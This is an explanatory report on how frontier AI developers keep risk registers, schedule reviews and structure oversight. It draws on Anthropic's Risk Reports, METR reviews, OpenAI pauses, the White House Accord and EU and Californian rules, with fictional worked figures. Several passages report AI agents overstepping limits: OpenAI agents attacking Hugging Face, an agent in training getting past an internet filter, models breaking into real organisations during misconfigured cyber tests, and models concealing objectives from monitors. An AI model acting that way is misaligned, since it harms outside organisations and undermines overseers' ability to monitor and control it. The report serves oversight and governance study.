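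Signs that a risk register isn't affecting decisions include estimates that haven't changed after two new model releases, residual risks that all sit just below their tolerances, and a planned action that is postponed every quarter. A good test is to ask each risk's owner which decision would have gone differently without the entry. A stopping condition ties the entry to a decision, but it only helps if staff check the register before a release instead of filling it in afterwards.

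Little is publicly known about the risk registers that AI developers keep. Stelling and colleagues found no company that publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it has identified, and they found concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways only at Meta and xAI. Meta's framework comes closest to a public register, because it links each catastrophic outcome to a scenario and to the abilities that would make it possible. But Stelling and colleagues read only published frameworks, so companies may keep much more detailed registers privately. The versions they read also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

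Developers have some good reasons for secrecy, since a full entry could show criminals which safeguard is weakest. Britain has the same problem with terrorism, so it keeps the full assessment classified and publishes a shorter version. In the 2023 edition, it grouped the most sensitive risks by theme and showed only their average scores. A developer could likewise publish its tolerances, broad ranges and stopping conditions, but leave out how to get past its safeguards.

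## How often should the risks be reviewed, and what should change as a result?

The hypothetical developer's register entry assumes ten serious misuse attempts a year and a model that scores 60% on the company's hacking test. Either number could be out of date by the time the board reads it. The developer has to decide when to review both numbers and what it must do if the results are bad.

### Reviews by date and reviews by event

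Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. If that length doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months, 2.8 in six and 8 in twelve.

These figures measure capability, not risk. Greater capability may not increase the risk at all if criminals' main difficulty is laundering the money. But a small gain may increase it sharply if the model can now complete the one step at which they used to fail.

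The review schedule should depend on how fast the risk grows compared with the room left under the tolerance. If a residual risk *r* doubles every *d* months, it reaches the tolerance *T* after *d* × log₂(*T*/*r*) months. The invented developer's best guess is 0.0005 and its tolerance is 0.001, so it has room for one doubling. If the risk doubled every four months, a six-monthly review would find that the developer had been over its limit for two months. If the board used the simulation's average, 0.00098, instead of the best guess, the developer would cross the limit in less than four days at the same growth rate, which is too soon for any review schedule to help.

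A review on a fixed date happens even if nobody has noticed a problem. A review triggered by an event can happen much sooner, but only if somebody spots the event. Suppose the developer reviews its entry whenever it sees six or more serious attempts in a quarter. If attempts average ten a year, this rule would cause a false alarm in only about 4% of quarters, according to the Poisson formula. But if the average doubles to 20 a year, about 62% of quarters would still have too few attempts to trigger a review. The developer therefore needs fixed-date reviews as a backup.

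A new model, a published way around the safeguards, a failed safeguard test and an accident at another company are all easier to recognise than a rising count. In November 2026, OpenAI described reviews that occur at each stage of a model's development, from training to release, instead of on fixed dates.

### Anthropic's reporting cycle

Anthropic has tried several intervals. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had let its staff get better at drawing out what the model could do, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also kept a trigger based on capability, a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency.

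The three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. Its explanation for then extending the interval from three months to six is plausible, since a team that tests every three months has little time to improve its tests. But doubling an interval after missing it sets an awkward precedent. A quick check every three months and a thorough one every six would also have given the team more time to improve its tests.

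Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when the company releases models. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication, so that the writers don't have to add last-minute changes. It covers every public model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

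For each model, Anthropic must set out the threats it considered, the evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards and how well they work. It must then assess the risk left after safeguards, for each threat and overall, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If the explanation relies on competitors' models being just as dangerous, Anthropic must compare its model's abilities and safeguards with theirs.

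The policy also requires Anthropic to report where its practice departed from the last report and which of its published safety goals it missed. If the company began using a powerful model internally between reports, it must also consider whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. Managers who know they must defend a decision again in six months have a reason to record why they made it.

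Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when an internal model is found to pose significantly greater risks than those models, and Anthropic then has 30 days from the finding to publish. Staff may therefore have used the model for some time before the 30 days begin.

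With a six-month interval and a 30-day lag, readers may be relying on evidence seven months old just before a new report appears. At the four-month doubling pace, models would by then handle tasks 3.4 times as long. The lag was longer for the pilot report on Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 20 August 2025 and finished writing 67 days later. The report of 14 August 2026 used the full 30 days, with a coverage date of 15 July. Claude Opus 5 came out between those two dates, so the report didn't have to cover it.

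### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

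METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A correct rating based on weak evidence isn't very reassuring, because the next rating may use the same method. METR's reviews can at least improve a report's text. In March, METR (2026) had already reviewed the original and revised versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, and published both reviews.

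Anthropic separately rates the risk of "misalignment in high-stakes settings", where a model that people rely on heavily could do lasting damage by acting against their intentions. In April, Anthropic called this risk very low for its Mythos Preview model, but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section, and settled on "very low". Seven weeks later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August raised the rating to "low".

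The August argument has the same structure as the invented developer's risk model. Anthropic divides the total into harm from misalignment it knows about, from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm would follow and how much of that harm the safeguards would miss. But Anthropic uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied together like the developer's numbers.

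Anthropic writes that its arguments probably still support an overall risk rating of "very low", and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that "very low" couldn't be right, because one of Anthropic's eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. He also notes that Anthropic doesn't strictly define its ratings, so a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

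The stated reason for the change is still good. When the hypothetical developer allowed for errors in its estimates, its average risk estimate nearly doubled, although its best guess did not change. A company that has just had several unpleasant surprises should raise its risk rating even if it can't say which argument was wrong.

METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight because they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. A heading in thezvi's later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead covers AI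 agents inside several companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) over the same month. This makes the companies easier to compare, but the findings go out of date just as quickly.

Few decisions clearly followed from the new rating. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic has no plans to release an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos, but it isn't slowing development broadly. Even the lack of a planned release may not be due to the rating. As thezvi points out, Model 2 might be too dangerous to release, or it might simply be specialised for internal work. Anthropic did at first use Model 2 only in places with better controls. On 31 August the company also said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

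The move from "very low" to "low" did not automatically cause any of this, because the policy attaches no action to either rating. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts how Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Since then, Anthropic has had to explain why the benefits outweigh the risks, and in August it concluded that they did. It could reach the same conclusion with a rating of "medium". A developer that wants its ratings to affect what it does should decide beforehand what each one requires. For example, "low" might require monitoring of every internal agent, and "medium" might also rule out starting a larger training run.

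Anthropic comes closer to this for automated research. It tests whether models can find the causes of problems that its researchers have solved, excluding problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. A board can track how far each new model is from 85% and set a lower score at which it wants stronger safeguards ready.

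### What Anthropic found when it looked back

The August report discloses several failures that nobody outside Anthropic could have known about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the largest, which lasted eleven months. The traffic came from about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on the models, and it skipped the filters because it was labeled "internal use". thezvi notes that Anthropic also changed its February verdict from "very low" to "low". The change appears in the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, so it probably reflects the missing filters. In February, Anthropic had given itself credit for a safeguard that wasn't running on part of its traffic, and correcting an error like that is the most useful thing a retrospective review can do.

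Another failure affects the evidence for later reviews. Anthropic's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This works best if training never rewards or punishes that reasoning, because otherwise a model can learn to write what looks good. Anthropic found that the reasoning had leaked into the reward calculation in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. More than once, it had believed that almost all such leaks were removed and then found more. Reviewers should therefore test at the next review whether a claimed fix has worked.

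The scheduled reports also missed some events entirely. In cyber evaluations from one outside partner, a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's models to the real internet, although the models were told they were in a simulation. Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI led it to search its old records. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the first search had missed.

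That case dated from January 2026, before the first Risk Report, and Anthropic disclosed it in September, after the second. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, finding the same four cases and no others that were as serious. An accident at a competitor had prompted a better search than the two scheduled reports had.

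### OpenAI's unscheduled reviews

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI should have been reviewing its risks, but it worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation had taken part.

On 7 August OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It started that run on 28 August, presumably based on the smaller runs it had been using to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. It began releasing Astra six days later.

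On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to block its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

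The second pause was much broader than the first, which suggests that OpenAI had learned it couldn't rely much on its containment. But OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and outsiders can't check its confidence. A developer should write the restart condition on the day the pause begins, before the delay has set it back much. OpenAI could have required, for instance, that no agent reach the internet in 1,000 closely watched test runs.

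Even that condition would be weaker than it sounds, because with no escapes in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a full training run of a million episodes could have about 3,000 escapes. Tests of this size can show that a barrier is broken, but not that it is reliable enough for training on such a scale, so the developer also needs a second barrier and an alarm that works within minutes.

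### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now impose their own deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers less time to report an incident.

| Rules | Scheduled reviews | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Safety framework at least every 12 months; reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
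| California's SB 53 | Framework at least once a year; summaries of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Framework at least once a year | 72 hours |

A yearly review of the framework is reasonable only if something else can prompt an earlier one, because the length of tasks that models can complete may have grown eightfold between reviews. The EU code has the best rule of this kind: a company that signs it must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The invented developer's register would make that rule easier to apply, because it lists the assumptions behind the risk estimate and the evidence that would change it.

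California requires developers to publish a new report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of how risky a model is while only their own staff are using it, which the public can't see. A developer may propose a slower schedule for these summaries.

The incident deadlines depend heavily on what counts as an incident. California's definition mostly covers events that cause death, injury or a full catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore not be reportable there. Under the EU code, it would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within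 five days. The five days start when the company learns that its model was involved, which for OpenAI was a week after the attack ended.

### The invented entry, six months on

Six months after filling in its register entry, the invented developer reviews it. All the figures are again fictional. The model is unchanged and still scores 60% on the hacking test. Hired attackers got past the safeguards in 10 of 100 attempts, which matches the analysts' estimate and is within the limit of 12. But more criminals are trying, and they have better tools. The developer logged ten serious attempts in six months, instead of the five it had estimated, and records of break-ins suggest that attacks now succeed twice as often.

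| | First entry | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards | 0.1 (judgement) | 0.1 (tested) |
| Chance that the attack then succeeds | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the damage reaches $1 billion | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Inherent risk per year | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Residual risk per year | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Share of attacks that safeguards must stop | 80% | 95% |

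The residual risk is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year, twice the tolerance. If it grew at a constant rate, it doubled every three months, so the developer has been over its limit for about three months. A quarterly review would have caught the risk just as it reached the limit.

To bring the entry back to 0.001, the developer must cut the chance of evading the safeguards from 0.1 to 0.05. If it can't, it must end general use of the model. It could still serve vetted customers if the vetting keeps out as many criminals as the developer hopes.

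The developer couldn't have learned this from the old stopping condition, because the model's score hadn't moved and the safeguards had just passed their test. The limit of 12 successes in 100 was right only while criminals made ten attempts a year and one attack in 20 succeeded, so the reviewer has to recalculate the limit as well as the risk. The old limit allowed for errors in the other two probabilities, and with the same allowance the new one is about 3 in 100. The test also needs more than 100 attempts, because 3 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

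The risk from theft of the model, which has a separate entry, has risen for the same reasons. With a 10% yearly chance of theft, it is now 0.1 × 20 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002, which alone is twice the tolerance. Neither better filters nor suspending public access would reduce that figure, so these measures alone cannot bring the total within tolerance. The developer could get the total back to 0.001 by cutting both the evasion rate and the yearly chance of theft to 2.5%.

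The board could raise the tolerance to 0.002, which would bring the misuse entry back within its limit without any work. Companies do revise their limits. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. It said the wording was hard to pin down, which is believable for a threshold that nobody has used before. thezvi accepts that a developer must sometimes relax a rule, but wants a much higher bar when a pending event prompts the change. The invented developer could meet that standard by restricting the model first and debating the tolerance afterwards, when no launch or revenue depends on the answer.

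## Who can check and overrule the people who own the risks?

In its six-month review, the invented developer estimated the risk of a billion-dollar attack through misuse at 0.002 a year, twice the tolerance of 0.001. The head of product owns that risk and can suspend access to the model on her own authority, but she is also responsible for the model's sales. If she reports 0.0009 instead, or finds a reason to wait for more data, somebody else has to notice and be able to overrule her.

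### Three lines and a board committee

Large companies often divide risk management according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the managers who run the business and own the risks their work creates. The second line is a risk function, which challenges the managers' estimates and adds up the risks across the company. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the first two do what they claim. It reports to the board, so the executives it criticises can't edit its findings. A board committee receives these reports and can press the full board to overrule the chief executive.

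Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would own the risks, specialists such as risk managers and compliance staff would challenge them, and internal auditors would give the board a separate view. He expected this to expose risks that nobody was covering and to help the board oversee management. In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he added that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. In both articles he argues mainly from practice in other industries. He makes a good case for this division of roles, but he doesn't show that it has made any AI model safer.

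A developer's safety staff don't all fit easily into the model. A team that builds filters against misuse runs a safeguard, so it belongs with the product managers, whatever it is called. If it also arranges the tests of those filters, it is checking its own work. Suppose the invented developer could hire any of three firms to attack its safeguards, and they would get through 4, 10 and 18 times in 100 attempts (fictional figures). Under the original limit of 12, the results from two of the three firms would have let the AI model stay on sale. A manager who wanted that outcome and knew which firm was weakest could simply hire that one. The risk function should therefore choose the firm, and internal audit should check that the results of every completed test reached the board, including unwelcome ones.

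### When results can't expose a bad estimate

If a manager at the retailer claimed an average of 4 successful frauds a year when the true average was 16, the count would exceed the limit in about 98% of years. If the head of product reports a yearly risk of 0.0005 when the true risk is 0.002, her estimate is also four times too low. But the chance that an attack exposes her mistake within three years is about 0.6%, and she may be promoted for the product's sales in that time.

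A risk owner can honestly underestimate a risk, because people who believe in a product tend to resolve doubts in its favour. Companies also tend to promote managers whose launches go ahead, so optimists rise if no outcome ever discredits their estimates.

Having someone else review the head of product's reasoning is nearly the only check on it. The reviewer needs to see the raw evidence, and someone other than the head of product must decide the reviewer's pay and promotion. Otherwise the reviewer has the same reasons to be optimistic as she does.

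If a company's analysts estimate that one successful attack in a hundred costs a billion dollars, an independent auditor can find out whether they settled on that figure before or after the company planned the launch, who proposed it, and which higher figures they discarded. But because the data is missing, the auditor has no better idea than the head of product whether the estimate is right.

### The White House Accord

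On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits. These correspond roughly to the usual roles in ERM:

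| Layer of the accord | Nearest role in ERM |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking into systems | Managers who own the risk |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Risk function and internal audit combined |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Outside assurance |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that problems get fixed | Board oversight |

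The internal team is the weak point in this structure. ERM separates the people who help design the controls from the people who audit them, but a company could satisfy the accord with one team that does both. The accord also has auditors check whether controls work as intended, but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If the invented developer intended its filters to stop 80% of attacks and they do, an auditor could approve them even though the developer now needs them to stop 95%.

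Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she stands to gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the gap is real. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, for example if one hired the firm that had designed its controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

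None of the four layers includes an explicit power to stop a release. The board committee has to make sure problems get fixed, but a company could release a model while still fixing them. No one can enforce the accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign.

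The White House has since begun to put the accord into practice. Its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December the task force met the companies and set the first dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would put the controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date.

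Oddly, each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards the auditor would check. An auditor hired early could help make the standards testable, but would then be auditing its own advice. The board committee, the only layer with authority over the chief executive, has the least firm commitment. Still, the dates let people tell when a company is late, which they couldn't do in September.

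### What European and Californian rules ask for

The EU code of practice is closer to the three lines model. Its safety chapter has signatories assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance to the board. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run the work that creates the risk, such as research or product development, so the invented developer couldn't put its head of product in charge of checking her own estimate. The code also generally requires outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta signed the White House Accord but declined to sign the code.

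California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The law doesn't require an audit, but it does require an anonymous channel through which staff can report dangers, and the company must share those reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. The channel may be the more useful provision when there are no outcomes to audit, because an engineer can report that a colleague discarded a high risk estimate, which an auditor might never find in the files.

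A separate Californian bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, addresses Desai's question of who the auditors are. It provides for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and for the public to report auditors' misconduct. A registry makes it harder for a disgraced auditor to find new clients, but enrolment alone doesn't show that an auditor can tell a good risk estimate from a bad one.

### Who approves what at Anthropic

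Under Anthropic's policy, the company's experts draft each Risk Report and their colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or release that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, receive the report and the internal criticism only after these two people have approved the report.

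The board and the Trust must themselves approve the report only when the argument that Anthropic adds little marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Extra approval makes sense there, because every company can use that argument at once. But the policy wouldn't require the board's approval if Anthropic judged a risk to be high in absolute terms and justified it by the benefits alone. The policy also doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role", so the people seeking approval may be the ones who decide whether they need it.

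Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. The three lines model would split these jobs up. Anthropic offsets this somewhat. Staff can report anonymously to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports. At least 200 employees also see each Risk Report without redactions, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading.

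The rules for choosing outside reviewers are more demanding than anything in the White House Accord:

- Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead.
- They need incentives to be candid, so a firm that depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies wouldn't qualify.
- The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither can the individual reviewers or their superiors, who also can't have close personal relationships with anyone there.
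- Anthropic consults its board on the choice, and the Trust must approve it.

However, the policy requires a full outside review only if a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. In Anthropic's August tests, its best model fell well short of the threshold, so METR's review in October probably went beyond what those two conditions required.

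The timing also limits what a reviewer can change. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive has normally approved the report by then, so reviewers are commenting on a decision already made. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board sees the report, which would be a clear improvement. For a release that is hard to reverse, the review should also come before the chief executive's decision.

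About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find that a report was late or that the Trust hadn't approved an outside reviewer, but wouldn't assess whether a "low" risk rating was right. The review is useful because a company that skips steps is hard to trust on anything else. But Anthropic could pass it even if a report gave credit for a safeguard that wasn't running, as its February report did.

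### Who can overrule Anthropic's chief executive

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out the company's ownership structure. The Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors through a special class of shares. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to work through the directors, replacing them if necessary, which is too slow to stop a release planned for the following week.

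Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The combination of founder votes and the Trust could protect safety from impatient investors, which is its stated purpose, but it is less suited to protecting safety from the founders' own mistakes.

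The members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the committee looks like a good fit for the accord's fourth layer. Narasimhan also knows a lot about deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. But two part-time directors can't find the flaws in a technical risk estimate without staff or advisers who don't work for the people who wrote it.

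The Standard also reports that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because of the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic is therefore exempt from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors, and its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. This gives an executive a say in choosing some of the people who are supposed to oversee executives, though it isn't improper.

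### The power to stop a release

OpenAI gives its board a clearer role. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The board's safety and security committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that this committee could require safeguards, including halting a release.

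The White House Accord lacks this power. The committee can use the power only if it learns of a problem in time, and OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. In September, OpenAI proposed giving vetoes to its head of safety and chief scientist. They would be able to act faster than the committee, but both work for the chief executive.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. One of them also periodically reviews how the company applies the framework. The framework gives no role to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so an outsider can't tell who would settle a disagreement between a council and the chief executive.

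The invented developer could solve the speed problem by letting either the head of product or the head of risk suspend general access to the model, but requiring both to agree before restoring it. The board committee would settle any dispute within a week. The company could lose up to a week of sales if the head of risk is too nervous, but an overly optimistic head of product couldn't keep a dangerous model on sale by herself. The committee should also control the head of risk's pay and dismissal, because he will become unpopular if he uses his power over access properly.

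### What an auditor needs to see

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) assesses ways for outsiders to check whether a developer follows its own framework. Such reviews can make a company more likely to comply and give outsiders some assurance, but they cost money, can damage the company's reputation and create security risks. Security is the hardest of these problems for a frontier developer, because the information an auditor needs to judge the safeguards could also help somebody defeat them.

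In the fictional example, the developer's latest estimate of the risk from theft of the model is 0.002 a year, assuming a 10% yearly chance of theft. If giving an audit firm a copy of the model raised that chance to 11%, the audit would add 0.0002 a year, a fifth of the developer's whole risk tolerance. The audit would reduce risk overall only if fixing the problems it found lowered the risk by more than that.

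The developer could instead let the auditor test the model on the company's premises without taking a copy. This removes most of the extra theft risk, but the company controls what the auditor can access. Evaluators who work inside the company for months, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to allow, would learn where to look, but they would also come to depend on the goodwill of the people they were checking. A government body such as AISI depends less on the company's money but still needs its cooperation. No arrangement gives an auditor complete access, perfect security and full independence, so it is probably best to use different auditors for different questions. A specialist with deep access could test the safeguards, while an accounting firm with no access to the model could check whether the results reached the board unchanged.

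An auditor who reads only summaries written by an AI developer's model is relying on the system being audited, a problem financial auditors haven't had to face. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that some have become better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It says that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline as a result.

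An auditor can find common problems by reading raw transcripts. If one transcript in 1,000 contained serious misbehaviour that the company's AI reviewer had missed, an auditor who read 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But Anthropic's latest search found four serious cases among about 481 million transcripts. A random sample of 3,000 would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any of them. For events that rare, the auditor should test the company's search by secretly planting 50 realistic incidents in the records and counting how many the company finds.

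### Risks to shareholders and risks to the public

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors what could go wrong. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page prospectus, and calls them perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", alongside a dispute with the Pentagon and the chief executive's reputation. Mowshowitz thought the filing understated the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. Both can be right, because the filing is alarming for a share prospectus but milder than what Anthropic's staff have said in public.

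A prospectus lists threats to the value of investors' shares. The public needs a different list, as two of the invented developer's risks show. All the figures are fictional.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Expected yearly loss to shareholders | Expected yearly loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest customer leaves | 10% | $10 million (10% of $100 million) | About zero |
| Billion-dollar attack through misuse | 0.2% | $0.6 million (0.2% of $300 million in claims and lost sales) | $10 million (0.2% of $5 billion) |

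Only the attack matters to the public, but losing the customer matters about 17 times as much as the attack to shareholders. A board that ranked its risks by the middle column would spend its time on the risk of losing the customer.

The gap widens as the disaster gets worse, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If the invented developer is worth $20 billion, an attack that costs the world $100 billion hurts its shareholders no more than one that costs $1 trillion. Insurance might normally close some of this gap, since an insurer that expects to pay for a disaster inspects the safeguards and charges careless companies more. But Anthropic warns in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and insurers are unlikely to closely monitor risks they won't pay for.

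Reducing one kind of risk sometimes increases the other. Anthropic warns investors that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which might reduce the value of their shares in the near term. A delay to fix a safeguard therefore counts as a risk in the prospectus, even though a risk register would list it as a safety measure.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors may therefore put safety first, but the duty doesn't specify how much profit to give up for it. OpenAI accepted a more specific rule in its agreement with Delaware: directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. This rule is easier for a board committee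 to apply, though directors could still persuade themselves that a profitable launch serves the mission.

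## Have these tools prevented disasters in other industries?

Banks, oil companies, NASA and nuclear operators were setting risk limits, listing hazards and reviewing them long before frontier AI existed, and all of them still had disasters. The tools may have prevented other disasters, but disasters that never happened aren't investigated. Researchers have tried to fill this gap in the evidence by comparing companies that manage risk well with companies that manage it badly, mostly in banking and insurance, where accounts and share prices make companies easy to compare.

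### Banks and insurers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Each year they scored the strength of each bank's risk function. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the bank's five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also depended on whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

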